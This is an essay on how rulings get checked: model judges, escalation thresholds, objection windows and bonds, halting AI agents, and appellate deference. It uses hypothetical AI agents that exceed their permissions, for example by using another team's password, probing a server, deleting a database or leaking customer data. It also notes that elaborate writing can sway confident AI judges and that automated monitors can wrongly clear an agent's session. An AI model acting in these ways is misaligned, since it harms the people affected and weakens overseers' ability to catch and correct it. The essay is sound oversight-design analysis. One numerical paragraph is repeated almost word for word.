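Some of the overlap may also come from bad answer keys. If the key is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. This matters most for accurate judges, because these false errors make up a larger share of their apparent errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of factual accuracy in which a person rechecked 26 cases where two strong judges had both been marked wrong. In 24 of them, the person found that the evidence did not support the official label. That was a different benchmark, but it is a reason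 to treat 0.56 as an upper estimate.

Mixing strong and weak judges produces more independent information. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. Whether this improved the rulings depended on the task. On general preferences, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

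For AI oversight, this means that using model judges from two companies guards against a model favoring its own family but does little against mistakes that both companies' models make. An evaluator who reports that "nine out of nine judges found no violation" should also report how often the nine have been wrong together on cases with known answers. Human judges vote more independently, but they are expensive.

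### Models as arbiters of market disputes

Prediction markets are a useful test for model judges because thousands of past questions have official answers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions that traders had disputed and that had since been settled. The models had web search and the market's rules, and were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model ruled three times on each question, and its majority answer counted.

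DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result on 232 questions, or 89.6%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close, while GPT-4o matched it on 78.4%. When the same question was repeated, Claude gave the same answer all three times on 96% of questions, but GPT-4o did so on only 64%.

"Correct" here means that the model agreed with UMA's token holders, which is weak evidence of good judgment given their bets and the fines for dissent. A model that agreed with the news outlets about Zelensky's suit would have counted as wrong. Web searches may also have given the models later information despite the instruction to ignore it, and even a legitimate search could have turned up the market price, which often reflects how traders expect the vote to go. Still, the result suggests that a model could predict most of UMA's decisions at far lower cost, which is useful to anyone who wants those decisions.

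Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models rule on each of 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same set of search results. Kalshi's staff had settled these questions. Their rulings are probably a better answer key, since Kalshi names its sources in advance, but they still come from one company. Most of the questions were easier than Polymarket's disputes because nobody had selected them for being contested.

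| Method | Agreed with Kalshi |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of three | 82.9% |
| Majority weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.1% |

If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 91% accurate. But the errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, so voting improved accuracy by about one point at best. Some of that correlation arose because the models had the same evidence. When Kalshi asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, none of the articles in the search results mentioned him, and all three models wrongly answered "No". A panel can't make up for missing evidence, although judges who search separately might find some that the others missed.

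The models in Kota's experiment changed their answers only 88 times out of 3,567, 45 times for the worse and 43 for the better. This suggests that Kota is wrong to blame the poor result after discussion on models talking one another out of correct answers. Most of the losses occurred before the discussion. Unanimous answers in the first round were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% when the same models ruled with no discussion planned, a difference that different prompts may explain. The experiment therefore shows that discussion did no good here, but not that it does harm. Institutions that like discussion, as football's panel does, can protect themselves by recording each member's vote before anyone speaks.

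The most useful result is about when to trust the panel. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average stated confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 97.9% right (563 questions) | 75.4% right (415) |
| Two against one | 56.5% right (46) | 58.2% right (165) |

A market could settle the first group, 47% of the questions, automatically and send the rest to people. The dividing line was chosen using the same questions it was tested on, so the 97.9% may be slightly too high. But the differences are large, which suggests using models to find the easy cases rather than to decide all of them.

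An institution probably can't identify the hard cases from the criteria alone. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict which Polymarket contracts traders would dispute, using only the rules and dates. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sorting hard cases from easy ones works better once the arbiter has seen the evidence.

### Letting confident rulings stand

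Escalation turns this idea into a procedure. A cheap judge handles every case and passes the ones it is unsure about to a stronger judge or a person, without waiting for anyone to object. The difficulty is deciding how sure the first judge must be for its ruling to stand. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for setting that threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

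1. The judge gives a ruling and a confidence. Simply asking a model how confident it is works badly. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbot answers, its stated confidence missed its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. The researchers instead showed the model a few past decisions by each of five people and had it predict how each person would rule. If the five simulated people agreed, confidence was high. This cut the average miss to about 10 points.
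2. People rule on a sample of cases, 500 in the main experiment, so that the researchers know how often the judge agrees with them at each level of confidence.
3. The researchers choose how much disagreement to tolerate, such as 10%. They start with a very strict threshold and gradually lower it, stopping before the disagreement among accepted rulings could plausibly exceed the limit.
4. On new cases, rulings above the threshold stand. The rest go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and if no model is confident enough, the case goes to people.

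The word "plausibly" in the third step means that a threshold passes only if the highest plausible true rate of disagreement is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge disagrees with people on five of the 100 sample cases that clear a threshold. The observed rate is 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 9%. That is still under the limit, so the threshold passes. With seven disagreements, the true rate could be more than 11%, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is only 7%.

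Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, aiming for 90% agreement with people, and repeated the test 1,000 times with different samples. They had promised to meet that target in 90% of the runs and met it in 90.8%, but the models ruled on only 55.7% of the cases. When GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was accepted without adjustment, it ruled on 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of the runs.

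The guarantee has limits that matter for judging conduct. It covers only agreement with the majority of human judges, who may share a misreading. It also holds only if new cases resemble the sample, and an AI agent with a new tool may soon produce cases that don't. A replacement judge needs its own test. Because the 90% is an average over all accepted rulings, a judge could meet it while getting every case of one rare and serious type wrong.

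### What escalation saves and where it fails

Recent results are good when the judge can check its answer against something. Li and colleagues tested a judge called JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. GPT-6 cost 277 times as much as JEV. The researchers accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise asked GPT-6. They had set that threshold using 96 other cases.

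On 1,610 new pairs of responses, JEV sent 31% to GPT-6. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Adding a cheap judge can improve on an expensive one alone because the two make some different mistakes, and JEV's were mostly in the cases it escalated. Escalation can't correct a mistake that both judges make. On a harder set of 350 problems, JEV was wrong on 75, and GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of those.

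Savings shrink as the cases get harder. In a live test on two new sets of difficult problems, the researchers first tried both judges on 100 cases from each set, then picked the most permissive threshold that kept a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss within two points. JEV escalated 74% of the pairs, and the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly at about three-quarters of the cost.

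In one task, Li and colleagues asked three judges whether general chatbot responses contained made-up claims, without giving them a source to check against. The judges were right only 53.5% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have separated its correct rulings from its incorrect ones.

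Rulings on whether an agent was reckless may have the same problem, since the judge can't look up the answer in the log. A developer would have to test the judge's confidence on past rulings about recklessness, because good results on factual questions may not carry over.

Elaborate writing can also mislead a confident judge. When JEV's confidence was 0.9 or higher, it was wrong in 7.9% of cases where the worse of two answers was more elaborate, and in 1.5% of cases where the better one was. An agent that writes long, careful justifications could unintentionally benefit from the same error.

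Even with accurate confidence, the right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If the next arbiter can be relied on to get the answer right, escalation is worthwhile when

chance of error × cost of a wrong ruling > cost of escalation

Suppose a human review costs $25 and a wrong ruling costs $500. A case should then go to a person whenever the model's chance of error exceeds 5%, or equivalently when its confidence is below 0.95. If the wrong ruling would clear an agent that had leaked customer data, and would cost $50,000, the limit falls to 0.05%, and no model's confidence is precise enough to support that. It makes sense to let a model dismiss minor complaints but to send every possible serious breach to a person, however high the model's confidence.

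### Whether human review catches a model's mistakes

Another approach is to have a person check every ruling. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings as an alternative to court, offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on documents. The model drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it takes effect. Documents-only cases are a sensible place to start because nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, and the reviewer can read everything the model read.

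But a reviewer who starts from a finished draft may just accept it. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites evidence of it in aviation, medicine, recruitment and public administration. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency.

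Making reviewers aware of the bias may not be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that it has organizational and personal causes as well as technical ones, while the Act's duty falls on the company that supplies the system. That company can add a warning to the screen, but it can do little about reviewers' workloads, because the company that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer gets and whether they have time to disagree with the draft.

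Suppose a model drafts 100 awards and gets 10 wrong. A careful reviewer corrects four of the errors and mistakenly changes one good award, leaving seven wrong. A reviewer who signs everything leaves all ten wrong. An outsider would see little difference between the two reviewers, since all 100 awards carry a human signature either way. Reviewers can also be too skeptical, as Anthropic's were when they dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks.

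Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is hard to prove because many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with. The organization can still test for it by giving reviewers the full records of closed cases, each with a draft ruling. A random half of the reviewers get a draft that favors the builder, and the rest get one that favors the client. If 70% of the first group rule for the builder and only 40% of the second group do, the draft swayed at least 30% of the reviewers, whichever ruling was right.

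If the effect is large, reviewers should write their own provisional ruling before they read the model's draft. This uses most of the time the model was supposed to save, so it is best kept for serious cases and those where the model's confidence is low.

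## Setting the objection window: who may object, for how long and at what cost

Having a person check every ruling is slow and expensive, so many institutions review only the rulings that someone contests. The first ruling takes effect unless someone objects within a fixed time. The length of that window, the cost of objecting and the rules on who may object determine which mistakes reach a second arbiter.

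### Letting a ruling stand unless someone objects

Blockchain developers call this design "optimistic", because it treats a claim as true until somebody disputes it. Suppose a quick ruling costs $5, a full review costs $1,000, and people object to 1% of rulings. An institution that waits for objections spends an average of $15 per case, compared with $1,005 if it reviews every ruling.

Objections on Polymarket are similarly rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 challenges among 159,447 proposed results up to November 2025, or 1.0%. Kota puts the rate at about 1.5%, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found disputes in 2,358 markets, less than 1% of those it studied.

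But a low rate of objection is reassuring only if people are checking the rulings. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) simulates a system that compensates customers for damage done by AI agents, in which a claim stands unless someone challenges it. When customers made inflated claims that nobody challenged, losses were about five times as high as in a normal run, even though the record would have shown no disputes.

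### Polymarket's two challenges

Polymarket describes the following steps for settling a contract.

1. Someone proposes a result and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the result by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the result becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A first challenge restarts the process, with a new proposal and a new two-hour window.
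4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. People first post evidence in UMA's online chat for 24 to 48 hours.
5. The token holders vote, which takes about 48 hours. A contract that goes this far takes four to six days to settle.

The restart is a quick way to deal with careless mistakes, such as proposing a result before the event is over. Nechepurenko found that a replacement proposal typically arrived within 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the version of the system. Only 253 of the 1,604 challenges were to a replacement, so most disputes ended without the market waiting for a vote. Disputes that drew a second challenge typically took about three or four more days.

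Polymarket's instructions say that anyone can propose a result, but that is no longer the usual practice. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) announced that platforms could restrict proposals to an approved list while leaving challenges open to everyone. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, the default list is for people with a history of accurate proposals. Restricting proposals but not challenges makes sense because a bad proposal wastes everyone's time, while an outsider may be the only person who notices a mistake.

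The approved list may have reduced challenges. On the version of Polymarket's system built for managed proposals, people challenged 0.26% of results, compared with 2.6% on an older version. But the two versions handled different contracts, so the list may not be the cause. In November 2025, a single account made 45% of the proposals on the newer version, while 39 accounts made the 64 challenges.

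### What a bond screens out

A challenger who wins gets the $750 back plus half of the proposer's bond, which is $375. A challenger who loses forfeits the $750. If p is the chance of winning, and the vote decides both the bonds and the contract, then

expected gain = p × $375 − (1 − p) × $750

This is positive when p is above 750 / 1,125, or two-thirds, so someone with no money in the market should challenge only when fairly confident.

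A trader who has bet on the other result has more to gain from a challenge. If a successful challenge would also bring in $10,000 from winning shares, the trader gains $10,375 by winning and still loses only $750 by failing, so the challenge is profitable on average whenever p is above 750 / 11,125, or about 7%.

| Extra money from winning the market | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
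| $500 | 46% |
| $10,000 | 7% |
| $100,000 | 0.7% |

The $750 bond deters pranksters and people who are guessing, but it does little to stop large traders with weak cases. A trader with $100,000 at stake has a financial reason to challenge even with a 1% chance of success, while one with $500 at stake does not, even with a 40% chance. The small trader also has to find the $750 in cash.

Raising the bond doesn't solve this. At $75,000, the trader with $100,000 at stake would need about a 35% chance of success for an objection to be worthwhile. That threshold is more reasonable, but hardly anyone else could afford to object. Small traders could pool their money, although they would have to organize within two hours.

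A challenge can be profitable even when it is certain to fail. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* found that trading usually continues after a dispute begins. If a trader holds 100,000 nearly worthless shares and their challenge creates enough doubt to raise the price to two cents, they can sell the shares for $2,000 and accept the loss of the bond.

A challenger's prospects are harder to judge because token holders may have bets of their own, and because the bond and the contract are decided separately after a first challenge. The security firm OpenZeppelin explains in a July 2026 audit of UMA's software that token holders eventually vote on the original proposal, which decides the bond, but the contract settles according to a replacement round. A first challenger could therefore lose the bond and still see the contract settle the way they wanted.

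Bonds also give neutral people little reason to look for mistakes. Suppose one proposed result in 1,000 is wrong and it takes $1 worth of time to check each one. Finding a mistake would cost about $1,000 on average, and the reward for a successful challenge is $375. The more accurate the first rulings become, the less it pays to check them. Polymarket gets around this because traders check the contracts they have bet on, but a system without such interested parties would have to pay people to look. (Forfeited bonds could help fund the arbiters, at least. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a new settlement method and estimates that one $750 bond would cover voters' rewards in 99% of the markets it would admit.)

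### Limited challenges and free ones

Major League Baseball limits the number of challenges instead of charging for them. Since the 2026 season, players have been able to contest an umpire's call of a ball or a strike, and a camera system then determines the correct call. Under the rules in Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge. They must do so immediately and without help from the bench, and the process takes about 15 seconds, according to Sports Illustrated. A team that has run out gets one challenge in each extra inning but can't save it for the next (ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season*).

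A team that loses a challenge may not have one later. Suppose keeping a challenge is worth 0.1 runs. If reversing an early call would gain the team 0.05 runs, the player should be at least 67% sure before contesting it (0.1 / 0.15). If reversing a call with the bases loaded would gain 0.4 runs, 20% is enough (0.1 / 0.5). As with a bond, people will object with less certainty when more is at stake, but here a rich team has no advantage over a poor one.

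Under baseball's limit, a team that has been wrong twice can't contest even an obvious mistake in the ninth inning. The limit is also better suited to questions that a camera can answer. The strike zone is as wide as home plate and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, so a player who is right will keep the challenge. Even with a zone defined this precisely, players won only about half of the first 1,228 challenges. On a subjective question, a reasonable objector may lose a challenge simply because the reviewers disagree.

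European law is more generous to people who object to content moderation decisions. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform free of charge for at least six months after it informs them of a decision. Many of them have never read the platform's policies, and some will need time to find out what they supposedly did wrong. More of the complaints will be weak if filing is free. To deal with this, the Act requires platforms to warn people who often file plainly unfounded complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a time.

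A six-month window would be impractical on Polymarket because nobody gets paid until the window closes. A platform's decision to remove a post takes effect at once, so the post stays down while the user decides whether to complain, and the platform can restore it later. An institution can therefore allow a long window when its rulings take effect immediately and are easy to undo.

### A medal lost by four seconds

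Gymnastics has one of the shortest objection windows in sport, and at the 2024 Paris Olympics it led to a dispute that is still going on. The American Jordan Chiles competed last in the women's floor final on August 5 and scored 13.666, behind Romania's Ana Maria Bărbosu on 13.700. Chiles's coach contested the score, and the senior jury raised it to 13.766, which won her the bronze.

The rules allowed one minute for such an inquiry. The Romanian gymnastics federation and two of its gymnasts appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which had a special panel at the Games to settle disputes quickly. On August 10, the panel ruled that the coach had made the inquiry one minute and four seconds after the score appeared on the scoreboard. It restored the lower score, and Chiles lost the medal to Bărbosu.

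Chiles had little chance to defend herself. CAS made a mistake in notifying the parties, so she and USA Gymnastics learned of the case on August 9, three days after the Romanians filed it (Sportlegis' *The Jordan Chiles CAS Award from the Paris Olympics* (2026)). Her lawyers at Homburger say this left her only hours to read the file, plan a defense and prepare for a hearing.

New video then emerged. Michigan Public (2024) reported that CAS told USA Gymnastics that CAS rules did not allow it to reconsider a final decision, even if "conclusive new evidence" appeared. Chiles turned to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which can hear challenges to CAS rulings.

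In January 2026, the court partly overturned the ruling and sent the case back to CAS. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise* (2026) explains that the video might lead CAS to conclude that the coach had made the inquiry in time, but the judges did not decide that question themselves. According to Sportlegis, they needed only to find that the video could change the result and that Chiles could not reasonably have obtained it earlier. An independent documentary crew had shot it, and neither she nor her federation had known it existed.

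The judges also criticized the sport's international federation for "gross negligence" because it had no system for enforcing the one-minute limit. If an official at the inquiry desk had run a visible clock and refused late inquiries, everyone would have known within seconds whether the coach was in time.

The court was stricter about another of Chiles's objections. She argued that the CAS panel's president was not independent because he was representing Romania in unrelated investment cases. The court held that she had raised this too late, since he had disclosed the work during the proceedings and she could have looked up his CV on the CAS website. It also found no evident conflict of interest. It seems harsh to expect an athlete to research her judges when she had only hours to prepare her whole case.

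CAS had not issued a new ruling by November 4, 2026. Reuters' *Gymnastics-Olympic medallist Barbosu suspended for two years for whereabouts failures* (2026) reports that the parties had asked CAS not to hold a hearing before May 2027. If CAS agrees, the dispute over the four seconds will have lasted at least 33 months.

### How long to wait, and when to reopen a case

There are good reasons for a strict deadline. Competitors need to know who won, and Bărbosu was entitled to rely on the same rules as Chiles. If four seconds late is acceptable, it is hard to explain why ten is not. But a one-minute limit is mainly meant to settle the result quickly, and enforcing it five days later could no longer do that. The panel's ruling restored the original score, which the jury had corrected on review.

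A longer window catches more mistakes but makes everyone wait. Suppose a prediction market holds $1 million that could earn 5% a year elsewhere. One extra day costs traders about $137 in lost interest. If that day gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a completely wrong payout, it saves $200 on average, which is more than the lost interest. The benefit depends on how quickly evidence appears. A few minutes may be enough for a football score, while a company's sale of bitcoin may become public only in a filing days later. OpenZeppelin notes that UMA's managers can already set a different window and bond for each contract.

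Some evidence will surface after any deadline, so a short deadline needs an exception. The Swiss court's two conditions are a good model: the new evidence could change the result, and the person relying on it could not reasonably have found it in time. The second condition discourages people from holding evidence back until they have lost. The exception must also stay narrow, or no result would be final. Homburger counts only six cases since 1989 in which the court has reopened an arbitration ruling this way.

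### Who objects to a ruling about an AI system

Unlike traders and gymnasts, people affected by an AI agent often never learn that a ruling exists, so even a six-month objection window is useless to them. When an automated monitor clears an agent's session, nobody receives a notice. A company whose server the agent probed may not even know that the agent exists.

The window should therefore start when the affected person receives notice and enough of the record to understand what happened. If the developer can't identify or reach that person, someone else needs standing, meaning the right to object and receive an answer.

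Users are the obvious candidates to file objections, because they know what they asked for and can often see that the agent did something else. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, complains in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic's behavior specification contains no rights or safeguards for users and no procedure for resolving conflicts among its aims. A document written mainly to guide a model may be the wrong place for users' rights, but users need them somewhere. Free filing would suit them better than requiring a bond, since most complaints will involve small sums.

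But users can't be the only objectors, because they sometimes benefit from the misconduct. A customer may be pleased when an agent finishes early by using another team's password without permission. That team should be able to object, even if it has no contract with the developer.

Outside monitors can object for people who don't know that they were affected. They have the skill to read a long log, but serious violations are rare, so monitors paid only for successful challenges would seldom earn anything, the same problem that Polymarket's neutral checkers face. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own system, which doesn't fund anyone to watch for false claims. Developers or regulators should pay monitors for their time, whether or not they find anything, and let them choose which cleared sessions to examine.

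Staff often see problems first. Anthropic's own employees found the transcripts that its automated search had skipped. An employee can object without depositing $750, but may risk a promotion or a job, which is worth much more. A confidential channel would reduce that risk, provided the arbiter who receives the objection doesn't report to the manager whose ruling is in question.

The model itself could also be allowed to object, though this is a less familiar option. It may be the only one to notice a problem in time to prevent it. Developers already invite some disagreement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) allows Claude to voice objections and to refuse work it considers seriously unethical, but not to resist human correction through deception or sabotage. It also lists several Claude models as contributors. OpenAI's Model Spec has also let models push back.

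Permission to disagree is weaker than formal standing to object. A model that disagrees in the middle of a task usually objects to the person who gave the instruction, and that person can tell it to continue. If the model had standing, its objection would go to a separate arbiter, who would have to record a decision and the reasons for it.

Letting a model object can be useful whether or not models have interests of their own. An objection may reveal that two instructions conflict or that the model has more access than anyone intended. The arbiter should treat the objection as a lead to check against the log, because models' explanations of their own conduct are unreliable.

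A model could file thousands of objections with almost no effort, and a bond would not deter an agent that owns no money. Baseball's challenge system would work better. Each agent could have a few objections per task and lose one only when the arbiter rejects it. Claims of serious danger should not count toward the limit, so that an agent that has used up its objections on trivial matters can still report a leak.

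### Halting first and reviewing afterward

Waiting for an objection is safe on Polymarket because the money stays put until the window closes, but an AI agent can delete a database in seconds, before anyone can object. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore sort an agent's actions by what it would take to repair the damage.

- If the software can reliably undo an action, such as a change to a file with saved earlier versions, the agent can go ahead.
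- If repair would leave a loss that people can measure and cap in advance, the agent can go ahead once its operator has deposited a bond large enough to cover it.
- If nobody can undo or cap the harm, as with leaked data, an irreversible payment or an effect in the physical world, a person must approve the action first.

In the second case, the operator tries to repair the damage before anyone claims compensation for the rest. The agent can keep working while people contest a claim, as long as the bond covers everything outstanding. In simulations, this cut uncompensated losses by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow account with the same payment rules did exactly as well, so the reduction came from the bond rather than the blockchain that held it. The automatic payments depend on signed records of what the agent did and what it cost. Subjective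 claims still go to an arbiter.

Approval in advance won't catch everything, so someone must also be able to stop an agent that is already at work. It makes sense to halt first when

chance of harm during the review × size of the harm > cost of the pause

Suppose a monitor sees signs that an agent is copying customer records. The suspicion has a 5% chance of being right, a leak would cost $500,000, and pausing the agent for an hour would cost $2,000. The expected loss from the leak is $25,000, more than the pause would cost, so the operator should pause the agent immediately, even though the alarm is probably false.

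American courts use a similar test to decide how much process the government owes someone before it takes away their liberty or property. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) apply this reasoning to hypothetical future AI systems that count as legal persons. They argue that the law would allow a quick suspension followed by a hearing, as it does with quarantine, because switching a system off is reversible if its operator saves its weights and state. The system would be inactive during the hearing, so an agent appointed in advance would argue for it.

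Alexander and Simon don't propose such rights for today's models, but their procedure is useful even without those rights. The customer who depends on a halted agent also deserves a prompt hearing, and the model's objection to the halt can go into the record while the agent stays off. They insist on regular review because a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. A customer whose agent is suspended indefinitely loses the service without a ruling. An operator could set a 24-hour deadline for the first review and require a named person to justify each extension.

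Some agents can't safely stop at every point in a task. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records might leave half of them unreadable. Before such a task begins, engineers should decide where the agent can pause and who will take over if it has to stop somewhere else.

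## Deciding appeals: when a reviewer should defer to the first ruling

A reviewer hearing an appeal will sometimes disagree with the first arbiter. Disagreement alone may not be a good enough reason to change the result, since the first arbiter may have spent longer on the evidence or know the subject better. A standard of review sets how much the reviewer should defer to the first ruling, from not at all to almost completely.

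### Three standards in American courts

How much American appeals courts defer to the first ruling depends on the kind of question. A guide from the Ninth Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, divides questions into the traditional categories of law, fact and discretion.

| Question | Standard | When the reviewer changes the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| What the law means | Fresh review (*de novo*) | Whenever the reviewer reads the law differently |
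| What happened | Clear error | When the reviewer is firmly convinced that the finding is wrong |
| What to do where the law leaves a choice, such as whether to postpone a trial | Abuse of discretion | When the judge ignored an important factor, relied on an improper one, or weighed them unreasonably |

Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) places these standards on a longer scale that ends with decisions no court will review, such as a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges. It explains that appeals courts give no deference on legal questions because their main job is to state the law. They also need to keep the law uniform, because if two trial judges read a statute in opposite ways and both readings stand, the same conduct is legal in one courtroom and illegal in another.

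Facts are different because a finding about one event doesn't bind anybody else. In a 1949 antitrust case about taxi companies, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a choice between "two permissible views of the weight of the evidence" is not clear error. The Court applied this in *Cooper v. Harris*, a dispute over North Carolina's voting districts in which a state court and a federal court had reached different findings. The justices reasoned that both findings might be permissible, so the state court's disagreement did not show that the federal court was wrong.

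The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) extended this deference to findings based only on documents, which an appeals court can read just as well as the trial judge. The usual explanation for deference, that the trial judge watched the witnesses testify, doesn't cover such findings. The Court reasoned instead that trial judges get better at finding facts through practice, and that a second reading by appeals judges would take a lot of work and add little accuracy. That argument matters for AI, where the evidence is nearly always a written log.

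Discretion deserves deference for another reason. If several answers are acceptable, a reviewer who replaces one with another hasn't corrected anything.

### Separating the questions in one case

Most disputes mix these questions. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), which FindLaw reproduces, the bankrupt company Lakeridge owed U.S. Bank more than $10 million and its own parent company $2.76 million. Its rescue plan needed the consent of a creditor who was not an insider, and the bank refused. A board member of the parent then sold the parent's claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon she was dating, and he approved the plan.

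The bank argued that Rabkin was an insider too. The bankruptcy judge had to decide what "insider" means, what Rabkin and the board member had done, and whether they had dealt with each other at arm's length, as strangers would. Any subjective ruling raises the same three kinds of dispute, over criteria, facts and judgment. The judge found that Rabkin had researched the claim as a speculative investment and that the couple kept separate homes and finances, and concluded that the sale was at arm's length.

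Everyone agreed that an appeals court should review the definition of an insider afresh and defer to the first judge on the facts. The Supreme Court held that the arm's-length question also deserved deference. Its test was whether answering the question is mainly legal or mainly factual work. Fresh review is appropriate when applying a standard requires a court to explain it further, because the explanation helps in later cases. The arm's-length question depended on the details of a single sale, so the Court deferred to the judge with "the closest and deepest understanding of the record".

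All nine justices agreed, but four of them worried that the lower court's definition of an insider might be wrong, in which case deferring to a ruling based on it would achieve little. One of the four, Anthony Kennedy, also had doubts about the finding itself, because nobody had offered the claim to other buyers who might have paid more. A reviewer should therefore check that the first ruling used the right criteria before deferring to it.

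### What a disagreement reveals

A numerical example illustrates the case for deference. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, the first judge is right 85% of the time, the reviewer is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent.

- The first judge is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of cases.
- The first judge is wrong and the reviewer right in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25% of cases.

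Suppose a case has two possible rulings, the first judge is right 85% of the time, the reviewer is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the first judge is right in 21.25% of cases, and only the reviewer is right in 11.25%. They therefore disagree in 32.5% of cases, and the first judge is right in 65% of those. A reviewer who always substituted their own view would lower accuracy from 85% to 75%. If the reviewer is instead right 95% of the time, only the first judge is right in 4.25% of cases, and only the reviewer is right in 14.25%. The first ruling is then correct in only 23% of disagreements, so deferring to it would usually preserve a mistake.

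The best argument for a clear-error standard is that even a weaker reviewer can improve on the first ruling, provided the reviewer can tell strong opinions from weak ones. Say the 75% reviewer feels sure in 40% of cases and is right in 95% of those, but in only about 62% of the rest. If this reviewer changes a ruling only when sure, and the first judge is right in 85% of the other cases, the final answer is right 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 89% of the time, which is better than either judge alone.

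The calculation assumes that the first judge is right 85% of the time in both groups. The gain disappears if the cases that look clear to the reviewer were just as clear to the first judge, who got 95% of them right. The gain also shrinks if the two judges tend to make the same mistakes, as model judges do. If they disagreed in only 20% of cases rather than 32.5%, the reviewer could catch at most a third of the first judge's errors, compared with three-quarters when errors are independent.

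### "Clear and obvious" errors in football

English football defers to the referee in this way on subjective calls. Under the Premier League's (2024) handbook for the 2024/25 season, the "Referee's Call" stands unless the video assistant considers it a clear and obvious error. The Premier League's *What's new in 2025/26* justifies this deference by saying that the referee is in the middle of the match and can get a feel for it. Tottenham Hotspur's *New rules for the 2026/27 Premier League season* lists the same high threshold among the league's current principles.

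The five members of the Key Match Incidents panel, which split over Alisson's penalty, first vote on whether the referee was right. If they decide the referee was wrong, they vote on whether the mistake was clear and obvious. This lets the panel keep separate counts of the mistakes that video review should have corrected and those it was meant to let stand.

BBC Sport's *Every VAR Error* (2026) reports that the panel found 25 errors in video assistant referee (VAR) reviews over the whole 2025–26 season, up from 18 a year earlier. The mid-season count was 13, up from 10, according to BBC Sport's *VAR Errors Increase* (2026).

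| Season | Missed interventions | Wrong interventions | Good advice the referee rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 38 |
| 2023–24 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| 2024–25 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| 2025–26 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 |

In 2025–26, most of the video assistants' errors were missed interventions, where the assistant deferred too much, rather than wrong interventions, where the assistant deferred too little. BBC Sport also reports 29 on-field mistakes that fell below the threshold for intervention, although its list names only 28. The threshold therefore left more mistakes in place than the video officials made.

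That doesn't prove the threshold is too high, because a lower one would bring more interruptions and probably more wrong interventions. The refereeing body says video review delayed the average match by 47 seconds, down from 64 in 2023–24. In a YouGov poll, 72% of regular viewers said video review made football less enjoyable, but only 18% of fans wanted to abolish it.

The yearly totals are hard to compare because the panel judges video assistants by the league's own threshold for intervening. If the league asks assistants to defer more, the panel counts fewer of their non-interventions as errors. Missed interventions fell from 25 to 13 in the season when the league introduced the "Referee's Call", and some of that fall may be due to the change in threshold.

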